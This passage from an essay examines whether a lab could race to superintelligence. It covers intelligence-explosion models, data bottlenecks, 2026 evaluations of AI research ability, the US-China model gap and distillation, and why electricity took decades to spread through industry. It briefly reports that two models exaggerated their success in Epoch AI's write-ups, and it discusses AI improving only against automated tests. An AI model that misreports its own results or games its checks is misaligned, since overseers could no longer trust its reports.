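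Davidson and Houlden include a limit on experiments in their model but still reach a central estimate of 1.2 for r, partly because they expect AI researchers to become smarter as well as more numerous. The disagreement is hard to settle with past data because the number of researchers and the number of chips grew together, so it is difficult to tell which produced the progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* therefore proposes giving researchers randomly assigned computing budgets and comparing what they achieve.

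### Data that only deployment can provide

An AI might automate its own research and still not learn to do much else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that labs lack the material for practising most kinds of work. Programmers have left a vast public record of finished code, while most other occupations have left descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. For instance, no lab has much data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and more efficient learning can't make up for data that nobody has collected.

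Simulations might not fill the gap, because an AI in a data centre would have no reliable way to check its progress. Reed notes that automatic graders approve many solutions to programming tasks that the software's maintainers would reject. An AI that improved itself against such tests might get better only at the tests. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Some information, such as what customers will pay for, also doesn't exist until somebody offers them a product.

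Davidson gives the opposing view in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. People learn from far less data than AI does (a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours), so much more efficient learning must be possible, and automated researchers might discover how to do it within months. An AI that had mastered law, video games and drug discovery from mostly artificial data would probably have learned how to learn, and would need only a little real experience to pick up the next skill. AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on data, and Davidson expects the market to find a way around the bottleneck.

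Reed replies that even an ambitious effort would be slow. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, a lab might need months of recordings before it could start learning from them, and its first attempts would probably fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI labs, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce human experts, and that people who try to rush it will "just produce slop." According to Transformer, most of the sceptics also expect superintelligence, but think it could arrive five or twenty years later than the optimists expect.

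If Reed is right, diffusion matters before superintelligence as well as after it, because a lab would need wide adoption to get the data to build it. Ding did not propose this role for diffusion. It would not automatically favour the country with the best-trained engineers. An American lab could learn from customers in Germany or India, and Reed suggests that labs might take over whole lines of business themselves to get the data. But a lab would find it very hard to pull ahead in secret while the rest of the economy stayed the same.

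Reed's argument is weakest for AI research itself. Labs employ the experts, own the code and record the experiments, so they can produce much of the relevant data themselves. But he thinks research still involves skills that nobody has written down, such as judging which ideas are worth a large experiment.

### How well AI did research in 2026

Researchers now test this judgement directly, usually under the name "research taste". The best result for AI comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared AI with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, with at least two experts for each problem. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did all the coding so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

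Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models. It matched the best human attempt on the problems with less than half the computing power for experiments, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The estimate that it was 2.3 times as efficient is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency matters for the shortage of chips because a lab whose researchers need half as much computing power per result has in effect doubled its supply.

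Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When they measured final scores instead, the doubling time stayed at about 14.6 months. As with chess ratings, whether progress appears to be accelerating depends on the measure.

In October 2026 Epoch AI ran a more open test than TasteVal, which gives the model its problem. The test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method,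 so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers reviewed and rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, though the test is closer to real research than most.

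Studies of how AI chooses problems are also discouraging, but they find different weaknesses. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers published in 2026 in four areas of computing. The AI proposals fell well short, mainly because the AI struggled to turn a promising direction into a concrete approach. In political science, by contrast, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. The two studies cover different fields and use different standards. In *IdeaTaste*, proposals score higher when they resemble what people went on to do, so an AI with better ideas than the whole field could get a poor score.

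The most useful figure for the growth equation would be how much AI speeds up a whole lab. The evaluation group METR has piloted a way to measure part of this. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used one well-defined task and compared two AI models with each other, not AI with unaided people. Its result can't be compared directly with the eightfold jump that Davidson and Houlden assume, which also describes a lab that no longer needs human researchers.

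The 2026 results are consistent with AI making human researchers considerably faster but not yet being able to replace them. They do not show that r is above 1, because people still choose most of the problems and the loop is not closed. But they make it harder to dismiss automated research as a distant prospect, since the best models already outperform the experts when they are given a problem with quick feedback.

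### What the mathematical proofs show

AI has gone furthest in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's AI, Claude, found the proof with some guidance from Alpöge, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A month earlier, an internal Claude model had found the core of a faster method for solving 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The result overturned an assumption behind a good deal of theory in computer science.

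These discoveries did not depend on diffusion. Labs could use their AI to settle questions that had defeated people for generations without waiting for factories to rearrange their machines or countries to train more engineers. A few companies can now produce major discoveries with models that nobody outside them has used. The proofs also count against a simple reading of Thorstad's pond analogy, since AI found results that people had missed for 167 years, but they don't show that each discovery makes the next one quicker.

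Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can check the answer. Alpöge's proof was written in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. An AI can therefore try many approaches, discard the failures quickly and know when it has succeeded. Testing a new idea for training AI requires training a model, and may require a much larger one to see whether the idea still works at full scale. In the month when one Claude model solved 3-SAT, Epoch AI reported that another had achieved 2% of the gain from a human training method. The model that solved 3-SAT, which is unreleased, might have done better on Epoch's test, but the contrast is what one would expect if quick checking matters a great deal.

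In some research, experts can't agree on what counts as success. For its TASTE benchmark, Anthropic asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety studies. It looked for pairs on which people agreed, yet it estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's verdicts only 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An AI can't practise against such a vague standard the way it can against the proof checker Lean.

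Some AI research can be checked quickly. Researchers can time a training program to see whether it runs faster, as in METR's experiment, and A in the growth equation measures this kind of efficiency. The feedback could therefore start there first. Ord remarks that the standard models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour more than in intelligence. A lab could then run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, while their judgement about which problems to work on improved much more slowly.

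## How long a leader can stay ahead

A lab that could run a thousand times as many AI researchers as before would be far ahead of its rivals, but only until one of them could do the same. The third premise of the race argument is that rivals would take too long to catch up. Chinese labs have so far usually matched American models within a year, and sometimes within a few months.

### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

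The best-documented estimate comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested until then, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing, by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties together to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

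DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. As with chess ratings, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 has an even chance. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own test results imply a lag of only two months. The choice of tasks explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one mathematics contest, but 44% to 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and kept some secret, so developers couldn't train for them. The Decoder suspects that the agency has a political agenda, and reports that independent measurements don't show the widening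 gap CAISI describes.

Epoch AI publishes an independent index that combines dozens of benchmarks. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on it by an average of seven months, and the lag stayed between four and 14 months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the think tank SCSP, puts the American lead at about 26 index points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 that November. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 158.

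Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaps of 3, 9 and 5 points equal leads of about two and a half, eight and four months. The lead shrank very quickly during 2024 and has gone up and down since, with no clear trend.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%. The gap can't have tripled between April and May, so these figures must measure different things. Converting any of them into months would require knowing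 how fast the scores were rising.

The gap also varies by skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 in one ranking of front-end coding. A week later, the British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

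That gap in hacking ability may not have lasted long. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, says an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu in September and found it could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months before the test.

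Even converting a score into a time lag involves a choice, because scores rise in jumps as new models come out. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 but scored lower, so 37 days understates its lag. Counting from the last American model that scored below it would overstate the lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines. Four to eight months is a reasonable overall estimate of the Chinese lag for models released by the summer of 2026, but it leaves out whatever the labs had not released.

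### How a lead leaks

When a lab publishes a better way to train a model, every other lab gets it at once. The leader can publish less, but if it takes most of its ideas from public research, it won't get far ahead of another lab that reads the same papers, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished ideas with them. They may not take any code, but they will remember which experiments failed, and that could save the new employer months. Some move from American labs to Chinese ones. The Stanford report covered by The Next Web found that far fewer AI specialists now move to the United States. This should eventually mean that fewer people take American methods back to China, but also that more do original work there from the start.

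A rival can also learn from the leader's product by distillation, which means training on its output. Anthropic alleges that in one such campaign, operators linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. These are an American competitor's allegations, but Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't show how much Chinese progress came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering.

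Distillation can copy only the answers that the leader's model gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if American labs block most requests for help with attacks, leaving few answers to copy.

Stealing a model's weights would transfer all its abilities at once. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and wouldn't automatically get the data and methods used to train it. Lacking the data and methods would matter less if the stolen model could do AI research, because it could help the thief work them out.

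Some labs give their weights away, so rivals don't need to steal them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A lab can't recall weights once it has released them, and the House committees say users can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

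American companies use these models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The House committees investigating Airbnb also investigated DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of this use is hard to trace because companies can adapt and rename the models.

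In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen accept that companies have ordinary commercial reasons for using Chinese AI, including lower costs and easier customisation. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A company that uses a model to answer customers' questions may care more about the price than about being a few months behind the frontier. So the country with the best models may not supply its own businesses. But the cheap supply could end, as some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

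Finally, a rival may have the same idea. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American frontier labs against a changing group of dozens of capable Chinese labs. If each of twenty labs, working independently, had a 5% chance of discovering a particular training method within six months, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would find it. If that lab then released an open-weight model, the other nineteen could study it.

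A follower that relies on distillation or theft can catch up with the leader but needs its own discoveries to get ahead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and help from American models. They ask how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, Chinese labs would slow down too, and the usual estimate of the gap in months would exaggerate how quickly they could overtake American labs.

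### What protects a lead

Computing power is harder to copy than an idea. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts that access. If a lab releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, the average age is six months, so Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

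Automated research would make chips even more important. With equally good software, a lab with five times as many chips could run five times as many AI researchers. But a chip shortage also encourages labs to use their chips better. In November, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) released a model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match models about three to four times its size.

Secrecy also helps. Zhipu had meant to release a much larger model that month but missed the date, partly because American labs had got better at blocking distillation, a person familiar with the matter told reporters. To block it, a lab can look for suspicious accounts, limit each customer's usage and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a rival model. These measures don't stop another lab from finding the same method by itself.

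The strongest protection against distillation is not to release the model at all. The economist Parker Whitfill has explained why a leader might need to do this. Suppose a leading lab uses its first model to build a second, uses the second to build a third, and then sells access to the third. A rival could buy access and use the third model to build a fourth. The rival would have skipped the cost of two generations of research and, in Whitfill's view, would now be in the lead.

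The last step seems too strong. The leader had the third model before any customer did, so it should finish the fourth first unless the rival has more chips or money. But the rival would have made up two generations by becoming a customer. Buying the leader's model doesn't give a rival the leader's research staff when people do the research, but it may when AI does, because the model being sold could also be the research staff.

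The reply to Whitfill is that a leader can keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one, or one that is good only at narrow tasks. It could also ration access, which would hinder a rival because running a whole research programme on someone else's model takes an enormous amount of computing. These limits would reduce the leader's sales, which help pay for its chips. They also work badly if only one lab adopts them, because customers and imitators can turn to the next-best American model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but Zhipu's model reached a similar level at hacking within five months. Zhipu may have learned from other American models that came out in the meantime.

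### The same six months at two speeds

A six-month lead is worth more when progress is faster. If software doubles in efficiency every six months, a lab that is six months ahead can get twice as much AI research as its rival out of the same chips. If software efficiency doubles every six weeks, the same six-month lead amounts to about four doublings, so the lab can get about 16 times as much.

The larger gap takes time to open, and it can close again. In the table below, one lab follows the same path as another, 24 weeks (about six months) behind. Each lab's software doubles every 24 weeks until the lab automates its research, and every six weeks after that. It stops improving when it reaches 64 times its level at the time of automation.

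| Weeks since the leader automated research | Leader's software | Follower's software | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 12 | 4 | 0.7 | 5.7 times |
| 24 | 16 | 1 | 16 times |
| 36 | 64 (ceiling) | 4 | 16 times |
| 48 | 64 | 16 | 4 times |
| 60 | 64 | 64 | None |

The leader has the full 16-fold advantage for only 12 weeks. It then reaches the ceiling and stops, and the follower catches up simply by continuing. Each further doubling before the ceiling would keep the advantage at 16-fold for another six weeks. With a ceiling of 8 instead of 64, the advantage would never reach 16-fold.

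The lag could also change. Leaks would shorten it, and a follower with fewer chips might take longer than the leader to make the same progress.

A time lead may already be becoming more valuable, though the evidence is faint. In 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, the frontier would have taken nearly seven months to gain 8 points. Frontier progress may have sped up, though a few well-timed releases could produce the same result.

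### When the benefits stay in one country

Years before these measurements, Ding had worked on the general problem of which technologies favour one country over its rivals. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, rate how strategic a technology is by multiplying three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

A technology's importance is its economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or risk that firms and individual branches of the military neglect because it falls on others. Nationalization is how much the externality favours one country over its rivals. Because these factors multiply, a technology that scores close to zero on any of them isn't strategic. Basic medical research is important and benefits people far beyond the laboratory that did it, but it isn't strategic because rival countries benefit too. Machine guns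 aren't strategic either, because most countries can easily make or buy them, even though they are essential to an army.

Ding and Dafoe describe several ways in which one country can keep an advantage. In some industries, accumulated experience keeps newcomers out. Research they cite on stealth fighters found that the know-how belongs to whole organisations, so a rival can't get it by stealing blueprints or even by kidnapping engineers. Such advantages often fade as a technology matures. Steelmaking, for example, had become standardised enough by the 1990s to spread easily. Other technologies, like the railways, mainly help the country that builds them because they improve many industries there at once. A country can also gain power over its rivals by controlling something they need. Before the First World War, Germany imported nitrates for explosives from Chile, which produced almost 80%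 of the world's supply. A British blockade then cut off the shipments.

They judged in 2021 that AI was strategic mainly in the way that railways and electricity had been, which fits Ding's later emphasis on adoption. But they expected some uses of AI to spread more easily than others. They thought armies would struggle to keep a lead in image recognition or supply planning, because these build directly on open civilian research. A lead could last longer in advanced weapons, where engineers have to fit AI into a complicated system.

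Self-improving AI would be an extreme case of accumulating experience, since each model would help make the next. But its know-how would be much easier to steal than a stealth fighter programme's, because a large part of it would be stored in a file of weights.

Chips are harder to copy. Ding and Dafoe consider them strategic because few firms have the money and experience to make them, many industries depend on them, and a supplier can cut them off. This suggests that an American lead in computing power would outlast a lead in algorithms, although Aschenbrenner valued the algorithms more and expected China to make good enough chips. China's delays in late 2026 fit Ding and Dafoe's account somewhat better, but both the chip shortage and blocked distillation contributed to them.

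## Whether AI needs decades to spread through an economy

A country with the best chips and models still has to put them to use. Ding expects this to take decades, and he usually compares it to the spread of electricity. Inventors had a practical dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, in the 1870s, but American manufacturers saw little effect on productivity until the 1920s. Whether AI will take as long depends on what slowed the adoption of electricity, and on whether AI could remove the same obstacles to its own adoption.

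### Why electricity took about fifty years

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside them. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that all the shafting turned all day, however few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

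Replacing the engine with one large motor left most of these problems in place. In the 1890s some factory owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on every machine. Owners could then take down the shafts and arrange the machines in the order the work was done. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

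Cheaper power was a small part of the benefit. Giving each group of machines its own motor typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of the cost of production, so this saved less than 1% of the total. Rearranged factories gained much more. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

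Leading engineers understood the advantages of the new layout by 1901, but productivity surged only two decades later, which suggests that factories were not mainly waiting for engineers to learn what to do. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old buildings and machines. An owner whose steam-powered factory still worked could not make money by scrapping it. Electricity was also expensive until large regional power stations replaced generators in individual plants, and its real price fell substantially only after about 1914. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Employers had more reason to use each worker efficiently, and the investment boom of the 1920s let them build new plants designed for electricity.

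Skills still mattered. David and Wright note that electrified plants needed reliable, long-serving employees because a mistake could disrupt the whole flow of work. But training more engineers in 1905 could not have made it worthwhile to demolish a factory building that was still sound.

The gains were large and broad when they came. Productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital together) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. By Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose 28% in the twenty years before 1919 and 72% in the ten years after. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries.

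### The productivity J-curve

Factory owners had to spend money on new layouts and ways of working before electricity paid off. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how such spending distorts the statistics. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers and makes 100 units a week. It moves ten workers to redesigning its operations, and output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity because they don't count the new design as output. When the ten workers return to production, the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, although the firm is only 10% more productive than at the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for uncounted investments connected with computers and software, and estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official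 figure.

On this account the dip is partly a measurement error, but for AI in factories it also seems to be real. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses about 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation on an index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. These plants also held more half-finished stock, bought more robots and shed workers. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster than other firms. About half of the productivity loss at older plants came from abandoning management practices that had been working well.

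A second method, designed to separate causation from correlation, gave a loss of roughly 44%. That estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had AI skills. Few managers would keep using a technology that caused such a large loss, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the typical plant. Both estimates are from before ChatGPT, when factories mostly used AI for prediction and inspection.

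The J-curve is a reason to be patient about weak productivity figures, but it is a poor basis for optimism. An important technology in its early years would look much the same in the statistics as a disappointing one.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Published estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The lowest comes from the Census Bureau, which asks a large sample of American businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest Census result. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares it with figures from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, which can see what its business customers pay for. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain,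 Germany and Australia.

| Who was counted | What counted as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses of all sizes (Lichtenberg) | Any use in the last two weeks | 25.0% |
| Ramp's US customers (Benaich) | Paying for an AI product in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Active use, according to an executive | 69% |
| Organisations in 97 countries, many of them large (Benaich) | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

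Most American businesses are very small, and the Census Bureau gives a firm with three employees the same weight as one with three thousand. By contrast, more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Within the Census survey, too, larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, up from around 30% in February, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%.

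Comparisons over a longer period are unreliable because the Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025, when it broadened the question, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. Since October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for all kinds of AI, so businesses that report using it may be using only a chatbot.

AI has spread quickly. Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883, and motors didn't make up a quarter of the capacity for driving machinery until 1909. AI reached a quarter of American businesses about four years after ChatGPT's release. But this comparison overstates how much faster AI has spread, because the AI figure counts every firm that uses it, even if one employee drafted one letter. The electric figure measures share of capacity, so a factory with one small motor added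 almost nothing to it.

Surveys of workers give a better idea of how deeply they use AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that the polling firm Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites another study involving Gallup that put weekly use at 28%. Frequent users told Gallup that they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how they worked with colleagues. We would expect this if people had added AI to their existing jobs, much as factory owners once attached motors to old shafts.

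None of these surveys measures whether firms have reorganised their work around AI. Occasional use may begin within days of buying a subscription, but reorganising means deciding which tasks to drop, who checks the results and what the freed employees will do. The long delay with electricity came at this stage. The closest evidence for AI is from manufacturing. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of American plants in a 2021 survey used any AI, and that the share was far lower after weighting for how intensively they used it.

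The usual figures for China measure chatbot users and cloud computing rather than firms' everyday use of AI, so it is hard to say which country's firms are ahead in that use, let alone in reorganising around AI.

### What AI has done for productivity so far

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year. Productivity in electrified manufacturing grew ten times as fast in the 1920s.

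Workers report larger benefits, but a small group gets most of them. In a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, 33% of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that the 9% of workers who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If that group saved ten hours each on average, the average saving across all workers would be about an hour and three-quarters a week, or 4–5% of a 38-hour week.

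The executives' answers are hard to reconcile with the workers'. The executives answered months earlier, when fewer people used AI and the models were worse. People may also overestimate the time they save, or use it for things that don't raise output. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time finishes no more contracts if the client takes just as long to reply. Getting more out of the saved hours would require changing the rest of the process.

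*AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that by November 2026 output per worker was rising fast in a few American industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls shrank. Gains in a few industries are normal early in a technology's life, but these are not yet as broad as the gains of the 1920s, when nearly every branch of manufacturing sped up together. Across the whole economy, building AI has had a more visible effect than using it. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware was running $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP.

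The current evidence therefore fits Ding's expectation of a slow start. We can't infer much from it about how quickly an AI that does a whole job would spread, because hardly any firm has been able to use one.

### An AI that brings its own skills

In the *Asia Policy* roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask in passing whether AI is unique because "its own self-replication" could drive its diffusion, and Ding's response doesn't address this. Their question is still the roundtable's most serious challenge to diffusion theory, because it concerns Ding's explanation of why some countries adopt technology faster than others.

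Much of the investment that comes before the payoff in the J-curve is skilled people's time. They have to study how a firm works, write the software that connects AI to its records, test the result and teach the staff. Unlike an electric motor, which could do none of this for the factory that bought it, an AI able to do an engineer's whole job could do most of it. What it learned at one hospital would also be available at the next as soon as somebody copied the system.

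Such an AI might not need the firm to reorganise. If it could use the same software as an employee, read the same messages and join the same meetings, a manager could give it the employee's work. Factory owners who installed motors without reorganising gained little, but they were saving only on fuel, whereas pay makes up more than half of national income in most rich countries. Even a crude replacement of labour could therefore matter enormously, and firms could profit from it while they worked out a better way to organise the work with the AI's help.

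There is little sign yet that AI is driving its own diffusion by taking over whole jobs on a large scale. If it were, one would expect layoffs blamed on AI to rise. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, though that count misses jobs that companies left unfilled. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reached a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but fell to 1,265 by October.

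### Obstacles that skilled AI would not remove

Reliability is the most immediate difficulty. An AI that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. A firm using it will want a person to check the work, and the number of competent checkers then limits how much AI the firm can use. At 99.9% per step, the chance of an error-free result rises to 90%, and the firm might check only a sample. So this obstacle should shrink as AI improves, and a superintelligence would presumably have overcome most of it.

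A better model is less likely to remove legal and political barriers. Someone has to be liable for a wrong diagnosis, and a hospital that can't insure an AI doctor won't use one, however skilled it is. Governments may also block a technology because established interests oppose it. Wei and Solingen think Ding's theory pays too little attention to these "political firewalls", and give the example of American efforts to obstruct renewable energy. If AI threatened to replace workers much faster than electricity did, those workers would have a stronger reason to demand protection.

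Physical work is slow for reasons that expertise can't fix. An AI engineer might design a new factory in an afternoon, but contractors would still need months to build it, and the owner would still have to decide that the old one was worth replacing. Crocker's manufacturers knew how much electric drive could add to output, but most of American industry still waited to adopt it. The Census survey provides some limited evidence for the same point. The largest estimated losses were at plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having AI skills, so overcoming the skills barrier did not prevent the dip. However, their AI could not plan its own introduction, and a future system that could might make the dip much smaller.

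The supply of chips and electricity also limits how fast AI can spread. Suppose a country has 30 million office workers and enough data centres to run 3 million AIs that can each do one office job. Even if every firm wanted to use AI, it could fill only a tenth of those jobs until more data centres were built. Goldman estimated that companies worldwide were on course to invest more than $1 trillion in AI during 2026, so this limit is rising. But during an intelligence explosion, labs would also want those chips for research. A chip running AI for a hospital can't be used to improve the next model, so a lab racing to stay ahead might leave the rest of the economy short of AI just when AI had become most useful.

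These obstacles make it unlikely that AI will spread at the same speed everywhere. Accounting, programming and customer service don't need to rebuild their workplaces to use AI, as factories did for electricity, and an AI that did the whole job could transform them in a few years. Factories, hospitals and building sites are more like the industries that were slow to adopt electricity. Four decades seems too long for the first group if AI can supply the skills, but may be about right for parts of the second unless robots improve a great deal.

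### Computing power in place of engineers

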